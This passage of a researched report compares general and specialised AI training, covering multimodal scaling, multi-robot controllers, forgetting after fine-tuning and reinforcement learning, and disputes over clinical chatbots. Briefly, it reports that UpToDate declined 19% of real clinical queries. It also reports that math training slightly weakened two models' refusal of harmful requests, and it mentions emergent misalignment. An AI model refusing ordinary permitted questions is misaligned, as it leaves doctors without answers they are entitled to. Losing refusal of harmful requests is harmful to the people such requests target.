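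Later work suggests that large mixed models can at least keep improving with more computation. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) covers models trained on images and text from the start, and reports that their loss falls with computation at almost the same rate as that of GPT-3, a text-only model. In both cases, ten times the computation cuts the loss by a little over 10%. These rates come from separate projects with different data, so this isn't a controlled comparison of mixed and text-only models at equal computation. A mixed model could also improve as fast as a text-only model but always remain worse at text.

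*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) reports that jointly trained models tend to rely too heavily on text, and that Chameleon, a model for text and images, needed a disproportionately large amount of text to maintain its performance. A hospital system that relied on a referral letter and neglected the X-ray would be worrying, even if its average score went up.

### Many robots, one controller

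A robot company usually has far less data than a language-model developer, because someone has to operate a physical machine to collect it. If broader training data helps developers who have little data, it should help robot companies.

The Open X-Embodiment project, which began in 2023, pooled data from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions, covering 527 skills. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), RT-1-X, a controller trained on the pooled data, beat the original method in four of five domains with little data. In domains with a lot of data, it did not beat RT-1, a controller trained for the particular robot. Both findings fit the language results well.

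The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, though. RT-1-X trained on a pool of data that was larger, as well as more varied, than any one laboratory's share. In the small domains, it was also compared with a different method. Some of its advantage in those domains may come from the amount of data or the difference in method.

Newer work hasn't settled this. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) notes that controllers trained on many robots show strong and consistent gains, but says it is hard to tell how much of this is true transfer. A robot arm might have learned useful movements from another arm, or picked up a general strategy for the task. The varied images may instead only have stopped it from depending on one camera view or background.

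Data from related machines can also be hard to combine, because two robots can record the same fact in different ways. *SPACE* (2026) trains a controller for one arm partly on 250 demonstrations from another. It replaces the second arm's readings of its own position with zeros, because the same numbers may mean different things on the two machines. The X-ray company would need to make a similar adjustment for scanners that record brightness on different scales, and pooling the images without it could do more harm than good.

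Developers can sometimes do without the broad pool of data. In *Shadow*, Lepert, Doshi and Bohg (2025) trained a controller on data from one robot arm and ran it on another, using no data from the new arm. During both training and use, they covered the robot in the camera images with a combined outline of both arms, so that the controller received similar images. On real robots, the average success rate was more than double that of the strongest alternative they tested. When a hospital buys a new scanner, the X-ray company might likewise do better to make the new images resemble the old ones than to train on images from every scanner it can find.

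## Experiments that add skills to a trained model

A developer who already has a good model would usually rather train it further than start again with broader data. To study the effects, researchers give a trained model extra training in one domain, then test it on that domain and on others. These experiments use language models, which start with a much broader range of skills than an X-ray reader has. But they still measure how new training changes old skills, which the X-ray company needs to know.

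There are two main methods. One is fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are worked answers, often from a larger model. The other is reinforcement learning, here with a program doing the scoring. The studies below use a version called GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt earns a credit of

(its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

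If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets a credit of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and training makes attempts with positive credit more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method depends on the model succeeding at least occasionally.

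### Demonstrations against reinforcement learning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on the same mathematics problems. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Alibaba had pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions. They trained one copy to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, and another by reinforcement learning that checked only its final answers.

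| Test (% correct) | Before | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

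Both copies became much better at mathematics. The copy trained on demonstrations got worse at programming and at most everyday language tasks, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on all 12 tests in the study.

Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 existing models. They compared these with an index that divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain on mathematics. The index can mislead when a model gains little at mathematics, because it then divides by a small number. This happened with a second model that they fine-tuned on shorter demonstrations, which scored 741.5 for other reasoning tasks. The reinforcement learning model scored 79.6 but did better on three of the four tests.

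Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less because the model trains on its own answers. The evidence for this is mixed. On mathematics, the model's internal activity shifted by 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and by 19.2 after training on demonstrations. But on the everyday language tasks the shifts were almost the same, 36.9 and 38.2, so their size can't explain the gap in average scores, which were 53.2% and 21.1%. The model's outputs fit the explanation better, because reinforcement learning left its next-word predictions much closer to the original ones.

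*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes reinforcement learning look less safe. The study started from the same model as Huan's team and drew its mathematics problems from the same source. After reinforcement learning, the model fell from 66.2% to 59.6% on following instructions and from 35.8% to 29.1% on spotting false answers, where Huan's team had seen gains. This time, training on demonstrations also taught more mathematics. The model trained that way scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% after reinforcement learning. So a developer may have to choose between a larger gain in the new skill and a smaller loss in the old ones. The two teams' reinforcement learning runs can't have been equivalent, because their mathematics scores were so different, and this may explain why the teams' findings on forgetting disagree.

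Some of the forgetting is probably a failure to answer in the required format. After training on demonstrations, Cheng and Huang's Qwen model scored 0% on one science test but rose from 42.4% to 56.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model that had lost its scientific knowledge wouldn't have improved on GPQA. The ability to follow a format should be easier to restore than lost knowledge, although a hospital couldn't use the answers in either case.

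### Which skills gain from training elsewhere

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training in other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (predicting what a program will do without running it) hardly improved unless the models were trained on examples of those tasks.

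They suggest that pretraining had already covered mathematics, code and science heavily, so practice in almost any domain could bring those abilities out, whereas the model still had to learn the rarer skills. Training in other domains also raised scores more on easy mathematics and programming tests than on contest-level ones.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 examples per domain. The table shows the change in each test score during training, in percentage points.

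| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The logic examples were riddles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on them raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. The model probably already knew the mathematics and was learning to work through a problem and state an answer, since these riddles are unlikely to teach that much mathematics.

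The science scores support the same conclusion. The test offers four choices, so guessing would score 25%, but the model started at about 10%, presumably because it was failing to give valid answers. Mathematics training raised its score to 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing.

### Transfer, or learning to answer

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, one that could already follow instructions and one that had only been pretrained. After mathematics training, the average score on logic puzzles for the version that had only been pretrained rose from 9.07% to 24.08%, which looks like strong transfer.

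Most of that gain came from one test of "zebra" puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. The pretrained version scored only 0.27% before the extra training, so almost any improvement in how it answered would have raised its score. Mathematics training raised it to 21.46% and code training to 31.24%. The version that could already follow instructions fell from 31.50% to 29.66% after the same mathematics training. That version's score on the knights-and-knaves riddles rose from 10.14% to 25.00%, however, so some of the transfer may be real.

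The gain from training also depended on the starting model in an experiment across languages. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, trained the pretrained and instruction-following versions of a Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 English mathematics problems. Over four tests in eleven languages, the pretrained version rose from 12.00% to 22.45%, while the instruction-following version rose only from 22.45% to 23.51%.

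A model can seem to have lost a skill through training when only the text around the question has changed. Li and colleagues trained the instruction-following version on knights-and-knaves riddles and then tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It scored 73.2% with the prompt format from its training and 1.8% with a different one.

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of real transfer in *REASONING GYM*. They wrote programs that generate unlimited problems of more than 100 kinds, and used these problems to train a 3-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.83% to 52.89% and its geometry score from 0.83% to 23.17%. Scores improved in 13 of the 16 reported combinations of training and test domain, and fell slightly in the other three.

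The gains depended on the model, though. Training on generated mathematics problems raised the Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test from 48.5% to 58.2%, but a similar-sized model in Meta's Llama family improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%.

Cheng and Huang's team trained a model that could already do some mathematics twice from the same starting point, for 200 steps of reinforcement learning each time. The first run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the second added 5,000 programming problems to that set. The model trained on both scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, against 33.1% for the one trained only on mathematics, and 31.4% against 25.2% on AIME 2025. Each contest has only 30 problems, but the mixed model also did better on two larger mathematics tests. So a moderate amount of code seems to have helped with mathematics here, unlike in Zhao's pretraining experiments.

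### What the old skills lose

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the mathematics training that raised puzzle scores lowered the average programming score from 67.46% to 60.60%. The score rose from 70.12% to 82.00% on HumanEval, where the model completes short functions, but fell from 64.80% to 39.20% on MBPP, another set of basic programming problems. The rise on HumanEval suggests that the model had not simply forgotten how to program.

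The effect on programming also depends on the kind of mathematics used in training. The model's average programming score dropped to 29.59% when it was trained only on a game of combining numbers to reach a target. It was 64.23% when the training included both that game and ordinary mathematics.

They also trained the model on combinations of domains:

| Training data | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | Puzzles (%) |
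| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.48 | 67.46 | 9.07 |
| Mathematics | 47.48 | 64.23 | 22.42 |
| Code | 19.17 | 73.95 | 22.55 |
| Puzzles | 29.47 | 71.35 | 61.98 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.72 | 44.90 | 49.78 |
| All three | 49.75 | about 73.6 | 49.73 |

The programming figure in the last row is calculated from the reported averages. Adding the other two domains slightly raised the mathematics score, which would please a company that sold a mathematics model. A company that sold a puzzle solver would see its main score fall by 12 points, even though the overall average was highest with all three domains.

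Training on harder problems can also weaken other skills. Cheng and Hao's team compared training on all their mathematics problems with training mainly on the difficult ones. The difficult set produced a higher score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test (21.7% against 15.8%) but a lower one on the HumanEval programming test (73.1% against 82.3%). The programming score fell sharply after about 100 training steps, so a developer who tested only at the start and end wouldn't know when to stop.

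The language experiment had another drawback. When Yang, Wu and colleagues added Russian versions of the same 1,000 problems, the average MATH500 score across eleven languages rose from 54.24% to 57.87%. Using twice as many English problems instead raised it to only 55.82%, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. But the English score, inferred from their averages, fell from 79.2% to 78.4%, a difference of four questions out of 500 that may be chance. The gain in the average came entirely from the other languages.

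The order of training can matter more than the choice of domains. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained their model on one domain and then another, and ran a separate final evaluation, with these results:

- A model that learned only science scored 38.3% on science, and a model that learned only mathematics scored 82.8% on mathematics.
- Mathematics followed by science gave 40.8% on science and 83.3% on mathematics, slightly better than either alone.
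- Science followed by mathematics gave 25.4% on science and 77.8% on mathematics, clearly worse than either alone.

The drop in science looks like ordinary forgetting, but the drop in mathematics doesn't, because the model learned mathematics last. Earlier practice in science seems to have left the model less able to learn mathematics. A stronger example comes from training on three domains. A model that learned science, then mathematics, then logic scored 63.80% on logic, while a model that learned only logic scored 88.14%.

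The researchers don't know why this happens, and they tested only one small model. Still, the X-ray company shouldn't assume that a skill is safe if it comes last.

### The same lessons in two different models

Cheng and Huang's team also gave the same mathematics problems to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. Of 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests.

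| Test (%) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contest programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Calling outside software (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

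Both models also got slightly worse at refusing harmful requests. This change was much milder than emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

One of Qwen's failures shows how a model can fail a test but still have the ability it measures. A user asked for five facts about axolotls, and the correct response was a single request to an outside program. The original model made the request and stopped. After mathematics training, the model made the same correct request but then generated the rest of the exchange itself and repeated the request, so its response was counted as wrong.

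Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen hadn't, so Qwen had more to gain from learning how to answer. Gemma also improved little at mathematics itself, from 80.9% to 82.9% on MATH500. A fairer comparison would use two models at the same stage of training. Still, a developer can't choose a training set based on its effect on a different model.

### A theory of shifting strategies

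Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has. They collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after mathematics training, and had another language model group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model searched a sorted list in eight answers, compared every pair of numbers in six, and sorted the positions in two. After training, it searched a sorted list in all 16.

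About an eighth of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original 16. Those strategies might be new or might have been too rare to show up in such a small sample.

In their mathematical model, a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that work on the most training problems, giving more weight to problems that the model represents in a similar way to the new task. Their central result gives the chance that the trained model will pick a strategy that works on a new task. In words, it is

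(the original probability of strategies that are both favoured and suitable for the new task) / (the original probability of all favoured strategies)

Suppose a model approaches a question by writing an equation (A), trying small cases (B) or looking for the answer in the text provided (C), with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training rewards A and B equally and never rewards C. A and B started with a total probability of 0.8, so A rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, B to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and C disappears.

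| The new task needs | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| B or C | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 |

The tasks in the top two rows start with the same chance of success, but the same training helps one and harms the other. A developer therefore can't predict from the starting score whether training will help or harm a task. The effect on the same task can also differ between models. If a second model used A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, its chance of success would fall from 0.8 to 0.75 on a task that needs B or C, and rise from 0.6 to 0.75 on a task that needs B alone.

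Demonstrations are riskier under this theory. Reinforcement learning rewards any strategy that reaches the right answer, but demonstrations reinforce only the strategies that the teacher uses. If the teacher always writes an equation, A rises to 1 and B and C disappear, even though B would have worked. This fits the experimental results. After training on demonstrations, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on ten. The teacher was a larger Qwen model, whose usual strategies were probably closer to the smaller Qwen's than to Gemma's.

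The result rests on strong assumptions. The list of strategies and the way the model represents each problem are both fixed. The representations of different training problems don't overlap, though the authors say a weaker condition is enough. Training runs until nothing changes, and the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks towards zero. The numbers in the example also depend on the model always succeeding once it has picked a suitable strategy.

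In this example, A and B both keep some probability only because they are exactly tied. If one relevant training problem accepted A but not B, the formula would eventually reduce B's probability to zero, as it does C's. If the new task had nothing in common with any training problem, all three strategies would keep their original probabilities. Real training stops early, so C would become rarer but not disappear.

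The theory explains the mixed results better than a general claim that mathematics helps or harms. But nobody can yet list a large model's strategies and work out which ones a training set will favour, so the theory can explain changes only after they happen. It also explains less about cases like the axolotl request, where the model did the right thing and then failed to stop.

It does suggest why an improved average can hide a lost ability. The team gave each model 1,024 attempts at each of 377 programming problems. Training on mathematics and code raised the single-attempt success rate from 19.7% to 31.6%, but the trained model never solved 22 problems that the original had solved at least once. One of these was to add up the differences between every pair of numbers in a long list. The original model solved it in 375 attempts, while all 1,024 of the trained model's programs were too slow.

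Training on one skill can also improve another. Qwen was tested on a task that involves moving boxes to their targets. Mathematics training raised its success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

### Protecting the old skills

The most direct protection is replay, in which the developer mixes old examples into the new training. Training on all domains at once is the extreme case, because the model never stops practising any of them. Yang, Wang and colleagues compared this with all six possible orders of mathematics, science and logic:

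| Training | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) | Logic (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three separate models | 82.76 | 38.28 | 88.14 | 69.73 |
| Best order (logic, mathematics, science) | 84.00 | 36.67 | 87.31 | 69.33 |
| Worst order (science, mathematics, logic) | 78.24 | 26.97 | 63.80 | 56.34 |
| All three mixed | 80.44 | 40.00 | 95.37 | 71.94 |

Mixing gave the best average score and avoided the severe losses caused by a bad training order, but its mathematics score was still about two points below that of the separate mathematics model. Cheng and Hao's team found less interference when they mixed six domains. Their mixed model matched or beat each single-domain model, though it trained on 18,000 examples and each single-domain model trained on 3,000. Li and colleagues' puzzle solver shows that mixing isn't always safe.

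Replay makes each round of training longer, and the developer must still have the old data. That may not be the case if, for example, a hospital allowed its scans to be used for only one project. For scale, Cheng and Hao's team trained two models on 92,000 examples from six domains, and the full training run for each took about three days on 160 processors.

Merging takes less compute because it needs no further training. The developer averages the parameters of the old and new models, perhaps giving more weight to the old one. But a network's behaviour doesn't change linearly with its parameters, so a model halfway between two good ones may be worse than both. The developer has to try several weightings and test each on the old and new skills.

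An adapter leaves the old parameters unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. In the common version, LoRA, the change to each large grid of parameters is the product of two thin grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, but an adapter of rank 16 for it needs only about 131,000. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but the old skills can still get worse while it is switched on.

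In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) used adapters throughout to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. They first trained it on 1,000 demonstrations, all about false statements. Its success rate at finding counterexamples rose from 30% to 35%, which could be chance. Its success rate at recognising true theorems fell from 27% to zero, because it now invented counterexamples to them. When the model was asked directly whether the theorem was true or false, the fall was smaller, from 36% to 21%, so part of the damage was a habit triggered by the wording of the prompt.

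A company could avoid this problem by keeping separate adapters for X-rays and conversation and switching between them. It would need a reliable way to choose the right adapter for each request, and requests that needed both skills would be awkward to handle.

Zouak's team repaired the damage with reinforcement learning, still using only prompts about false statements. When they rewarded only complete success, recognition of true theorems rose to 65% and success with counterexamples reached 50%. A reward that gave partial credit and penalised giving up also brought success with counterexamples to 50%, but recognition of true theorems reached only 34%. Testing the model only on counterexamples, the new skill, would not have revealed this difference.

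The demonstrations took less than five minutes on one consumer graphics card, while the repair took about nine hours, over 100 times as long. The recognition test contained only true theorems, so a model that called everything true would have scored 100%. A developer checking whether an old skill has recovered needs to test both positive and negative cases, just as the X-ray company would need to test its reader on both collapsed and healthy lungs.

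## Direct comparisons of specialised and general systems

A hospital choosing an AI system usually can't run training experiments, so it compares finished products. One such comparison started a public dispute in 2026 over chatbots for doctors. In June, researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York published a study in *Nature Medicine* in which three general models beat two products made for clinicians. By the end of the month, another group had published the opposite result, from a study that the maker of one of the two clinical products had helped to run.

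### The NYU study

The two clinical products were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, both built around a language model. Products of this kind usually search a library of medical texts for passages relevant to a doctor's question, and the model bases its answer on those passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, first compared the products with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 public test questions. The general models won. For the *Nature Medicine* version, the team switched to newer general models and used three tests:

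- MedQA supplied 500 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
- HealthBench, a set of health conversations published by OpenAI, supplied 500 prompts. Each comes with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Three language models applied the rubrics and decided by majority vote.
- The "real clinical queries" were 100 questions that clinicians had typed into NYU's private version of GPT during routine work. Twelve physicians marked the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians marked each answer.

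The scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and the journal's published *Peer Review File*.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (out of 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
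| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general models scored higher than the clinical products on all three tests, but the margins varied a lot. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. On the real queries, both clinical products did about as well as Google AI Overview, the free summary that appears above ordinary search results.

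All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical products overall. They agreed much less about individual answers, with agreement of 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most disagreements were by one point, so the averages are probably more trustworthy than any individual score. Their ratings showed no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts.

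Refusals complicate the result for UpToDate, which declined to answer 19% of the real queries, compared with 1–3% for the general models. If every refusal received the lowest mark, UpToDate's average on the questions it did answer would have been about 3.7, as good as Gemini's. If refusals earned some credit for safety, that average would be lower. A doctor who wants an answer may not care whether a system falls short because it has less knowledge or because its makers set it to be cautious, but these are different problems.

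OpenEvidence scored worst on clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. Their supplementary data suggest that this conclusion was too generous. Among 101 optional comments that physicians left on low-scoring answers, OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers, but also 12 of the 33 about missing safety-critical information, more than any other system.

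### The objections

Two anonymous reviewers had raised most of the technical problems before publication. In the first version of the study, OpenAI had made the HealthBench test, the model that marked the answers and the model that scored highest. Vishwanath's team responded by replacing the single marker with the panel of three and adding the physicians. One reviewer still objected that general models were marking general models, and the team agreed to treat the physicians' marks as its main evidence.

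The companies' loudest complaint was about contamination. A model trained on the test questions may reproduce memorised answers, and both MedQA and HealthBench are public. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said his company had deliberately kept such answers out of its training data. But Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, points out that OpenEvidence had earlier advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, which makes its contempt for exam questions less convincing. Contamination also can't explain the result on the 100 real queries, which had never been public.

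OpenEvidence had a better point about HealthBench's rubrics, citing one of its own answers that scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, argued that language models tend to favour text resembling their own when they mark answers.

A more awkward problem is that the researchers queried the two kinds of system differently. They reached the general models through APIs, with web search on. The clinical products had no public API, so the team typed each question into a website by hand, and hidden settings on those websites may have shortened or reshaped the answers. A reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, but the team declined because doctors have to read whatever format a product gives them. Leaving the answers unmatched is reasonable if the aim is to choose a product, but it makes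 the study less useful for learning how specialisation affects a model.

The test dates also made the comparison less fair. The team collected the clinical products' answers to MedQA and HealthBench between September and November 2025, but queried the general models in February 2026, including a version of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Both public tests therefore compared new general models with older versions of the clinical products. The team did query the products again in February for the test on real clinical queries, which is another reason to give that test the most weight.

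OpenEvidence also questioned the researchers' motives. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the company said that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power an in-house medical AI, that it had refused, and that the paper then "coincidentally appeared". OpenEvidence asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and NYU required.

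An outsider can't settle that argument. The study suggests that hospitals should develop their own models from institutional data, the kind of project OpenEvidence accused NYU of pursuing. But the physicians didn't know which system had produced each answer, so the researchers' motives would have had little chance to affect the marks, though they could have affected the choice of the 100 queries. The team released its rubric and some sample questions but not the full set, which makes that suspicion harder to dismiss.

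### The study that OpenEvidence helped to run

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. The resulting preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. The questions were lightly reworded to protect privacy.

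Each of the 149 physicians who took part saw questions from their own specialty. For each one, they read two answers side by side, with the systems' names hidden, and chose the better answer on five criteria or called it a tie. The main measure was

win difference = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

A system that wins 45 comparisons out of 100, loses 20 and ties 35 has a win difference of +25%. These are the results for physicians who saw the answers without citations:

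| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | +24.7% | −2.1% | −1.5% | −21.1% |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6% | +3.5% | −13.7% | −19.4% |
| Quality of sources | +38.8% | −2.7% | −14.1% | −22.1% |
| Ease of checking | +26.2% | +0.5% | −8.6% | −18.0% |
| Completeness | +30.9% | +3.1% | −3.8% | −30.2% |

OpenEvidence won on every measure, but its lead in accuracy shrank to 9.6% when the researchers counted only answers that a physician had called "much better", which means many of its wins were modest.

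Answer length explains part of GPT-5.5's poor results. Its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. But length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's success, because its answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, and its win difference for accuracy was still +17.2% when its answer was shorter than the other system's.

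OpenEvidence's involvement in the study is an obvious concern. The company supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, carried it out, emailed the physicians and paid those who took part. But none of the researchers was affiliated with the company, and the statistician analysed the results with the systems' names hidden. The team also published all the questions, answers and ratings, which the NYU team had not done.

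OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.8% responded. Physicians who answer a company's email may think better of the company than those who don't, and about half of the final group had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians without accounts also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin, with a win difference for accuracy of 22.6% compared with 33.8% among account holders. Familiarity with its style may therefore have influenced the ratings despite the blinding, but it can't explain the whole lead.

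The physicians also worked quickly, taking a median of 127 seconds to read two medical answers and judge them on five criteria. Their accuracy ratings are therefore better understood as specialists' impressions than as fact-checking. The same caution applies to the NYU marks, which also came from physicians' judgement rather than an agreed answer key.

### Why the two studies disagree

Each study took its questions from users of the kind of product that performed better in it. The NYU queries came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a version of GPT, and the later study's questions came from doctors who had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. Doctors probably learn what each tool is good at and choose which one to ask accordingly. If so, both results could be correct for the questions used without showing which system is better at medicine in general.

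Oermann gave Palmer a more specific version of this explanation, saying that the NYU questions were short while those in the second study were far longer. That may be true on average, but the 20 questions that Feng and colleagues print as a random sample are each a single sentence or less, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

The choice of questions can't fully explain the conflicting results, because both teams also used HealthBench, though they sampled different questions from it. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored 62.6 on HealthBench and every general model scored at least 77. When physicians in Feng's study compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria, with a win difference of 14.1% for accuracy.

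The studies differ in two other ways. Language models marked the NYU answers against a rubric, while physicians compared pairs of answers in the second study. The NYU team also used a version of OpenEvidence for the rubric test that was about nine months older than Feng's.

Feng and colleagues tested how much the choice of grader matters by having GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers for accuracy and usefulness, as Bonis would have predicted. But the three models mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so a bias towards "family resemblance" doesn't guarantee that a general model wins.

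### Counting dangerous answers

Neither study focused on severe errors, which are rare but matter more to a patient than a small difference in clarity. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a test for such errors, built from 1,100 cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists. Experts rated the potential harm or benefit of 4,249 possible actions. The test counts how often following a system's advice could lead to severe harm, including harm from actions it failed to recommend.

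The July 2026 update covers 20 general models and four clinical products: OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, Amboss and Glass Health. Palmer reports that the clinical products made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases and the general models in 8.9% to 24.6%, so even the worst clinical product did better than the best general model. Fortune (2026) reports that the general models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which are newer than anything in the NYU study. It also reports that Doximity Ask came first. Doximity advertised this result, but the differences between the four clinical products were not statistically significant.

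Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so much of the clinical products' advantage must come from leaving out fewer important recommendations. This is surprising because physicians in the NYU study complained more about OpenEvidence's omissions than about any other system's. A product that is thorough when given a full case may give a doctor an incomplete answer to a quick question.

This is better evidence for the clinical products than Feng's study, because no company chose the questions. But the researchers published some sample cases, the marking rubric and their code before companies agreed to give them API access, so a company could in principle have adjusted its product before the test. UpToDate doesn't appear in the results, and companies that expected to do badly had good reason not to take part.

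The size of the gap isn't fixed. One of the NYU study's reviewers noted that a clinical model beat the best general model only very narrowly in an earlier version of the same test. Wu and colleagues also found that general models improved when several worked together on a case. Some of what the clinical companies sell may be careful engineering around a model, and a hospital could do similar engineering around a general model.

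### Separating medical training from everything else

The three studies compare products, and none isolates the effect of breadth. OpenEvidence and UpToDate are specialised in that they serve clinicians, but they accept open-ended questions from every branch of medicine, and a reviewer of the NYU study called them medically "generalist". Their companies don't disclose which base models they use or how they trained them. A clinical product could win or lose because of its medical training, the age of its base model, the quality of its search engine or an instruction about how long answers should be.

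Smaller comparisons have the same weakness:

- *Battle of the Bots* ranked 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. The top two were OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant.
- In *GastroGPT*, a model customised for diseases of the digestive system averaged 8.1 out of 10 on ten simulated cases. Claude averaged 7.0, Bard 5.7 and GPT-4 5.2. These were early versions that their makers have long since replaced, so the result is mostly of historical interest.
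- *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. The exception was Google's MedGemma-27B, which often came second.

In the HIV study, the medical models differed from the general ones in size, age and overall ability as well as in specialisation, so their worse performance doesn't mean that medical training was useless. The same caution applies to the other comparisons.

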